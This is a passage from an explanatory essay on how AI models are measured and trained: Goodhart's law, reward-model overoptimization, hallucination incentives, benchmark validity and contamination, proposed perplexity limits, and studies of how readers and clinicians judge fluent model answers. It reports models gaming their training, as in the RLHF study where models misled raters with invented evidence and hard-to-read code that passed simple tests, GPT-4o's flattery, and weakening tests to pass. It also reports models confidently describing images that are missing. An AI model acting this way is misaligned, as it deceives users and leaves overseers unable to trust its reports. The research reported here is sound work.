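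The calculation also assumes that very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and noise and finds only a weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. If very large errors are common enough (the noise has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), then among the top scores, a higher score goes with less of what one wanted. A leaked exam can have a similar effect. If 1,000 students take it and full marks go to ten who bought the answers and only two who didn't, a student with 95% is more likely to know the material than one with 100%.

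In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes a system outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. People who write clearly about kidney failure usually know about kidneys, but we learned this from human writers, who did not learn to write by predicting trillions of words as language models do. *Embedded Agency* points out that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, since the proxy may work well under mild selection and give no warning that it will fail under stronger selection.

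Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with a goal but does not cause it. A careful writer checks the facts and fixes the grammar, so good grammar is a sign of accuracy, but running a careless report through a grammar checker improves only the grammar. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a system that learns from ratings may start to reward length, and the answers then get longer without getting better.

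In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the measure, such as a company that trains its model on the questions of a test it knows customers will look at. The model itself could also game the measure. According to the 2022 study, its own models were too weak to do this, and its results should be applied to stronger models with caution.

### Training on what raters like

Preference training usually relies on a reward model, a second network that learns from raters' comparisons to predict which answers they would prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Those scores are a proxy for the raters' judgement, which is a proxy for the quality of the answer.

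The 2022 study measured what happens when a language model is pushed hard towards high scores. Hiring people to rate everything would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the human, and its scores counted as the truth. Smaller reward models learned from its labels. When the researchers had a language model write many answers and kept the one that a small reward model scored highest, the true score followed the curve

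$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the output from what the language model would otherwise write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, the same kind of mismatch that appears in the training loss. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true score rises until d = α/(2β), then falls, returning to its starting value at d = α/β.

Optimising a proxy therefore improves the target up to a point. After that, the true score falls while the proxy score keeps rising, and developers normally see only the proxy score. Training the reward model on more comparisons lets the true score rise further before it peaks. But the true score in this experiment came from another network, so the experiment left out any mistakes that human raters make.

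*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people accepted wrong answers from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of preference training. Raters had three to ten minutes to judge each item, which was either an answer to a question about a long passage or a computer program. After training, the models were better at convincing the raters but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The trained models were more likely to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that raters tried.

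Training rewarded these models for answers that looked right, though nobody had trained them to deceive. Making an answer look right was apparently easier to learn than making it right. The models were small even for 2024, and raters with a few hours would have caught more of the errors. Still, many people who ask a chatbot a question spend less than three minutes on the answer.

A similar problem appeared in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. By OpenAI's account, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company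 released it anyway. Because the feedback came from users, the failure can't be attributed to hired raters working in a hurry.

Developers now do much more of their training on tasks that a program can check. The reward no longer depends on a rater's taste, but it is still a proxy, because the program checks only what someone thought to write into it. If a model's task is to make a program pass its tests, for example, it might do so by weakening the tests. Anthropic has thousands of training environments of this kind, each a set of practice tasks with rules for awarding the reward. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents in which AI behaviour departed from what people intended. When the checker is complete, as when Lean confirms a mathematical proof, the proxy is nearly the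 same as the target and a model can optimise for it without restraint, although the person setting the problem must still state the right theorem.

### Marks for guessing

The language model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, even though it was told to answer only if it knew. Kalai and colleagues use this example to explain why models confidently state falsehoods, an error usually called hallucination. They argue that prediction training produces these errors and that testing preserves them.

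Kalai and colleagues argue that training can produce errors even when the data contains none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn the ones in its training text, and some of those appear only once. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new, an idea that goes back to Turing. They derive from this that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only on prediction should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could avoid these errors by declining to answer, but people rarely write "I don't know" after "Her birthday is", so training on prediction does little to teach it to decline.

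*Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defined a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it wrote something true that Wikipedia left out. Theorems that use this definition are about departures from the training texts, and only indirectly about errors.

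Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" even when p is 1/365. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular evaluations they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests will end up with one that guesses.

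Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The examiner picks a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and with 75% it costs three. At 90% it costs nine, so a model that is 80% sure would expect to lose a point by answering and should say that it doesn't know.

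OpenAI, where most of the paper's authors worked, illustrated the problem with two of its models on a set of short factual questions. The last two columns below show scores in points per 100 questions, calculated by applying the penalties to OpenAI's figures.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |

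o4-mini ranks higher on an ordinary leaderboard, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The comparison is slightly unfair to o4-mini, since nobody had told it about a penalty for wrong answers.

A program that always printed "I don't know" would score zero and beat both models under either penalty. Penalties therefore reward a model for declining questions it would probably get wrong, but the examiner still needs the number of right answers to measure how much the model can answer correctly. The scheme also works only if the model can usefully estimate how likely it is to be right. Nakkiran and colleagues found that some post-training disrupts this ability, and including penalties in post-training might help to restore it.

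### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A reasoning test, for instance, needs questions that can't be answered without reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences that presented benchmarks for language models. It found that many of the tasks were weakly linked to the abilities they were meant to represent, and that only about one article in six used statistical tests to compare models.

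Psychologists use two standard checks of whether a test measures the ability it is named for. Its scores should agree closely with those of other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less closely with those of tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. The second is harder for AI benchmarks to pass because a model with more training tends to improve at nearly everything together. If scores on a "reasoning" test rise and fall with scores on a general knowledge test, the test's name is not evidence that it measures reasoning.

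Even a well-designed test loses its value when its questions leak into the training data, a problem known as contamination. Test questions are often public, and developers collect training text from the public web. Suppose a model would get 60% of the questions right without having seen them, but it has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions. It scores 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72%, but we should expect it to score no better than 60% on new questions of the same kind.

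Errors in a benchmark can help expose memorisation. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, contain mistakes, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A model that knew every subject perfectly would therefore score about 93%, and a score well above that would suggest it had seen the answer key. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, after which companies mostly stopped reporting MMLU scores.

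SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 real bugs and requests from software projects. A model has to change the code, and the project's own tests determine whether it succeeded. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 but said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. A rise of a few points near the top could therefore come from better programming, better recall or luck in matching what a faulty test required.

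None of this makes benchmarks useless. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind combined many of them in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives each model m a single capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a steepness α:

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Epoch's Capabilities Index gives each model a number for its capability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A program adjusts all the values until they fit the known scores as well as possible. One number per model could fit scores on dozens of different tests only if models that did well on some of them generally did well on the rest, so the scores must reflect something broader than knowledge of particular questions.

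### Tied on the index, 17 points apart on the job

In October 2026 Epoch AI began testing models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why ordinary benchmarks might mislead an employer. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, their designers aim them at the limits of earlier AI rather than at human performance, and developers sometimes train for them, like a student cramming for the SAT.

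Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that first round, at 65%. They were also the top two on Epoch's index, so at that point the benchmarks had correctly identified the leading models.

The agreement didn't last. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including new versions of both leaders. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the index, but Fable averaged 82% on Epoch's work and Astra 65%. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be careful about using models to grade models.

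Models that tie on the index's average can still differ greatly in particular skills, so a tie doesn't show that the index is broken. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software. For an employer choosing a model to write software, the software score would have been a better guide than the overall score.

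Epoch's own work is a small and unusual sample of what people do for a living. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. Realistic tasks don't settle which model is better in general, because there may be no overall ranking. The benchmarks were good enough to identify a few leading models, and anyone choosing between those would learn more from trying them on the work they need done.

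### Prediction as a speed limit

Benchmarks become less useful over time, so some researchers would rather go back to judging models by the quantity that training minimises. Pachocki (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use this quantity to compare their models and agree on limits.

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss L:

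$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely options. The loss is also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss measures prediction and not success at tasks, but is fascinated by how well it still matches models' perceived performance in the real world.

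Pachocki argues that most other AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He also describes such a predictor as a compressor. A token that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a model that predicts a text better can store it in less space. The model can improve its predictions only by finding regularities in the text.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The table lists the abilities that Pachocki links to each level, as reported by 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*.

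| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solving long-open mathematical problems |

Small changes in log-perplexity can correspond to large changes in ability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

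Pachocki wants companies to promise not to go below agreed levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that he doesn't say where the first limit should be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that a week later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up.

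One obstacle to comparing models is that companies split text into tokens differently. If a passage has a total loss of 90 and one model reads it as 100 tokens, the loss per token is 0.9. A model that reads the same passage as 80 longer tokens would have a loss of about 1.13 per token, even though it predicts the text equally well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises this problem and adds that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted its curve. Companies could fix this by reporting loss per character, but they would still need a common text to test on, and a published text could end up in training data.

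Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered on 4 December by publishing his own company's curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but thinks it would make a poor limit on its own, chiefly because it ignores what models learn from reinforcement learning afterwards. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

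| | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan thinks low loss guarantees a minimum level of ability but doesn't set a maximum. He also expects that such a limit would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where flawed training environments can teach bad behaviour.

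Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki had conceded that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability score has the weaknesses of the benchmarks behind it, as the November comparison at Epoch showed. Under a limit, a company would also benefit if its model did badly on those benchmarks. Kaplan's proposal to place outside auditors inside the companies might help with that.

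Neither measure would settle whether a model understands. In the Australian example, the predictor that copies the texts' mistakes has a perplexity of about 2.5, while the one that is almost sure of Canberra has a perplexity of 6.4. Lower perplexity on a large and varied text usually goes with more ability, presumably because a model runs out of easier ways to predict the text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. But so far companies have had every reason to minimize their models' loss. Kaplan points out that a developer could change its training methods so that the loss looks worse without weakening the model, and a limit based on loss would give developers a reason to do so.

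## Experiments on how readers judge fluent answers

People who ask a chatbot a question rarely know the model's loss or benchmark scores, and if they don't know the subject either, they have to judge the answer largely by its wording. Psychologists have studied for decades how wording and presentation affect belief, and some have now run experiments with language models.

### ELIZA and the boat ride

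Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* how his chatbot worked, hoping readers would stop being impressed by it. ELIZA scans a sentence for keywords, splits the sentence around the most important one, and fits the pieces into a stock reply. For example, a rule for "I am" turns "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", and it works the same way whatever follows "I am". If ELIZA finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or returns to something the user said earlier.

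Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If you mention a long boat ride and a therapist says "Tell me about boats", you assume the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum argued that ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and that they themselves supplied the knowledge and insight they saw in the program.

People now call this tendency the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum offered an explanation for it but didn't measure how common it was. ELIZA's low score in the UC San Diego Turing test suggests that most people can recognize it as a machine when they are looking for one.

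### Colours, repetition and truth

Psychologists use "fluency" to mean how easily a person takes in a statement, not how well it is written. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Some were in blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, and others were in paler colours such as yellow. The students judged the easily visible statements true more often.

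The finding that high colour contrast makes statements seem truer has become less secure. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which colour contrast had no effect on judged truth. People did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast had made reading easier. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their results with earlier ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

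Repetition has a much more reliable effect. People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, and *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* describes this result as very robust. A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues estimated the effect at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, depending on the comparison. Readers may therefore find a chatbot's mistake easier to believe when it repeats a misconception they have often seen, such as that Sydney is Australia's capital.

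However, these experiments changed the colour of a sentence or how often people saw it, without changing its wording, so they are only indirect evidence about whether people trust an answer more because it is well written.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 adults in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some judged GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and others judged a small version of GPT-4o on trivia. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities, but didn't show this to the participants.

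They first measured calibration, the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right. They sorted the ratings into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here |Bₘ| is the number of ratings in bin m and N is the total number of ratings. With GPT-3.5, the participants' error was about 0.29, so their confidence was off by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too high. The models' own confidence was considerably closer to the actual accuracy of their answers.

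Part of this error may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the questions right. Someone used to a chatbot that is right 85% of the time might rate every answer as 85% likely to be correct. Their ratings would be 30 points too high on average, even if the explanations had not swayed them.

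The second measure is less open to this objection. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the results for the 122 participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations.

| | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
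| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but readers received very little of it. Participants who thought they knew a topic well were not measurably better at judging answers about it.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model with fairly good internal confidence writes explanations that don't reflect it: preference training tends to reward length, and once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. Either mechanism could produce explanations that are simple and satisfying without being probably true. Chacón Sartori, borrowing from the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls simple and satisfying explanations "lovely" and probably true ones "likely".

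### Longer answers and expressions of doubt

The other 179 participants saw explanations that Steyvers and colleagues had altered. In these versions, the models wrote that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of an answer, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34.

Participants had less confidence in answers that expressed doubt, and the least in those that began with "I am not sure". They were also more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. Longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the table's scale, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the difference was not reliable.

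Both scores are low partly because the researchers varied the expressed confidence independently of the model's real confidence, so readers who trusted "I am sure" were relying on a useless cue. The instruction to sound unsure also changed the reasoning. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity, but when told to sound unsure, it added that they might be moving in different directions. Some readers may have lost confidence because the argument was bad.

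Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if a model's wording always matched its real confidence by keeping only the ratings where it did. Readers' calibration improved, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is promising, although no participant used such a model.

But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little if a person doesn't know a better one and can't look it up.

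In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Vaguer phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

Kim and other colleagues followed this with an experiment on 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. But they relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Readers therefore respond to more than smooth wording, but they have little to alert them when a wrong explanation is consistent.

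### Judgement without evaluation

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the word "epistemia" for a condition in which a language model's plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. They divide human judgement into seven stages, including perceiving a situation, reasoning about it and checking for errors, and argue that language models have only superficial counterparts to these. In their view, epistemia would remain a problem even if every answer were accurate.

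That paper makes an argument and reports no new experiment. Its main data come from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that Quattrociocchi co-wrote. Six models read the homepages of 2,286 news sites and rated each site reliable or unreliable. They flagged 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard, a company that employs people to rate news sites, considers unreliable.

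The models did almost as well when they saw only the web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. They seem to have relied heavily on what they had already learned about each outlet. This supports part of the thesis, because a model can apparently judge a page with very little reliance on its content. But an outlet's reputation is a good reason to trust or distrust it, and most people would consider reputation too.

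Loru and colleagues also had 50 Italian adults without special expertise follow the same procedure as a group of AI agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and decided whether the site was reliable. On the 27 sites that both groups rated, the agents caught every unreliable one, while the people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. But the agents also rejected 77% of the sites that people had judged reliable. This makes their result less impressive, because a program that rejected every site would also catch all the unreliable ones.

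Both the agents and the people ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents gave more weight to who owns and funds a site, which professional fact-checkers also look at, while the people gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. The people's greater concern with style is some evidence that readers treat good writing as a sign of reliability, although a ranking of criteria only shows what people say matters to them.

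Loru and colleagues found that people and models both put accuracy first, which complicates the idea that people evaluate while models merely imitate evaluation. They suggest that people put accuracy first because they deliberate, and that models do so because of word associations. They may be right, but they didn't measure the processes behind the rankings.

The experiment can't show that language models make people stop evaluating, because the participants never read a model's answer. Sapienza University of Rome's press statement *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* (2025) overstated the results in saying they showed how AI platforms influence what millions of people consider true.

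Quattrociocchi and colleagues' strongest claims about the models conflict with other evidence. They say that language models have no internal signal of uncertainty and can't decline to answer. But in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the models' token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the factual questions in OpenAI's comparison. They also argue that because a model produces text by sampling probable tokens, it can't evaluate claims. This argument is another instance of the redescription fallacy.

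The worry about readers is more plausible. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) calls the thesis "a sound warning built on the wrong comparison", and agrees that text can now look like knowledge without having gone through the usual ways of establishing it. Researchers could test this by letting people check a chatbot's answers and recording how often they do. Not checking isn't always a mistake, though. People who read a train time off a timetable don't check it either, and they are usually right to trust it.

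### What people learn from use

In the experiments with language models, people judged a few dozen answers at most, whereas many users have years of experience. People can learn to adjust their trust. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a study in which participants at first believed a confident eyewitness more than a cautious one, but began to discount misplaced confidence as they gained experience.

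People who learn to distrust fluency in one setting may not distrust it in others. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) taught people to associate easily processed statements with falsehood. The association was harder to teach when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast, and what people learned with colours didn't carry over to repeated statements. Similarly, someone who has learned to distrust a chatbot's references might still trust its equally fluent summary of a tax rule.

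Lupyan's appeal to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is more convincing as an argument about experience, because people who use a tool for months on tasks whose results they can see are testing it. A programmer soon finds out if the code doesn't run. But a student who puts a wrong date in an essay may never hear about it, so continued use is much weaker evidence that the chatbot gets dates right.

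Lupyan also notes that the public took little interest in GPT-3, despite its enormous store of knowledge, but loved the fine-tuned version in ChatGPT. ChatGPT was more popular partly because it was better at conversation, although this also made its knowledge far easier to use.

Even experienced professionals can misjudge how much a system helps them. In 2025, METR had 16 software developers work on projects they knew well and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI but afterwards estimated that it had made them 20% faster. The developers could see whether their code worked, but they couldn't compare it with the same task done without AI. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown result is out of date.

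These experiments don't measure how often a doctor or lawyer would catch a fluent mistake. Most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants lacked the specialist knowledge to answer the MMLU questions on their own, while a professional can compare an answer with what they know, look at the original documents and ask a colleague. Professionals also answer for their mistakes, and people paid about $12 an hour to rate trivia don't have that reason to check. But someone who has seen a system get 200 routine cases right may not look closely at the next one, and an experiment with 40 questions is too short to detect that.

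## Fluent errors in medicine and law

Doctors and lawyers are better equipped than most readers to catch a fluent mistake, and research on clinics and court filings gives some idea of how often they do. It also helps explain why models go wrong. A model may not understand a problem, but it may also lack a fact, or have learned in training that guessing is rewarded more than declining to answer. Sometimes the model answers correctly and the person who asked doesn't act on it. These problems call for different remedies, and an error count alone isn't enough to choose between them.

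### The same medicine in a different question

Models do very well in medical exams. Four leading models of 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national exam, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. In a German comparison, *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, the three chatbots got 93% to 96% of 200 questions right, while medical students averaged 35% on the same questions. (Students sit that test every semester from the start of their degree, so many of them had not yet covered the material.)

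In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores depend on familiar answers. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. In one, the correct answer had been to reassure the patient. A doctor who reaches that conclusion and doesn't find it on the list should choose "None of the other answers".

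All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both trained to reason step by step, lost the fewest. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right answers to 57 and o3-mini from 65 to 54. The other four models lost between 18 and 26 questions each, and the weakest, Llama 3.3, fell from 55 to 29.

This is some evidence that the models relied on recognising answers, but a sensible exam-taker might also hesitate to pick "None of the above", which is seldom right in an exam. Many medical questions ask for the best option available, so someone might settle for the second-best treatment. Bedi and colleagues didn't give the altered questions to doctors, so we can't tell how many a doctor would lose. But the awkward format was the same for every model, so it doesn't explain why Llama lost 26 questions and DeepSeek-R1 only six. More of the weaker models' original scores probably came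 from recognising familiar answers.

Changes to a patient's story can also affect a model's judgement. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), GPT-5 reversed a correct judgement in five of 40 cases when researchers introduced contradictions. Three other leading models stayed correct in those five cases. All four did equally well at recognising which problems were urgent.

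### Questions about a missing image

Many medical questions come with a scan or a photograph. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked such questions without the images. On one set, from the medical journal JAMA, GPT-5's score fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%. Those questions also describe the patient, so a doctor might get many of them right without the image.

For a stricter test, the researchers picked 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. Each had five options, so guessing would give 20%. They also shuffled the options, or replaced the wrong ones with irrelevant options from other questions. GPT-5 scored as follows:

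| | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original options | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options in a new order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options irrelevant | 90.9% | 20.0% |

GPT-5 did much better with the images, so it clearly used them. Without them, it still scored well above chance until the familiar wrong options were removed. It may have seen some of the questions in training, as many are public, or learned which diagnosis tends to be correct among a particular set of options. Either way, part of its score on the original questions did not come from reading the images.

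In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They take this as a sign that models match images to labels without combining them with the text. But they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read, and GPT-5 still followed the new image about half the time.

GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it often refused to answer. Guessing would have scored higher, but refusing is much better for a patient. The researchers instructed every model to reply only with one of the options, so they are partly responsible for the other models' guesses.

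That excuse doesn't apply to the results in *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models about images without supplying any images or adding other instructions. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a scan, heart trace or skin photograph that didn't exist, its common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis anyway.

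Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since the model had no X-rays to read, the questions must contain clues to their own answers, so a high score on this benchmark is poor evidence that any model can read X-rays.

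Training can remove much of a model's tendency to describe absent images, which looks like a severe failure of understanding. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained models on questions paired with the right image, a blank one or a wrong one, and rewarded them for declining in the last two cases. Across ten models, the rate of unfounded answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, and the models stopped describing blank images altogether, though they also declined to answer questions about some valid images. The training adjusted only the language part of each model, so the information that an image was blank must already have been reaching that part. Before this training, the models apparently had little incentive to use that information.

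### What the public got from chatbots

An exam question includes the relevant facts, but people who ask about their own symptoms have to decide what to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions to consider.

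The Oxford researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine. Participants read a scenario, imagined it was happening to them, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
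|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right level of care about as often as the comparison group did, but the comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

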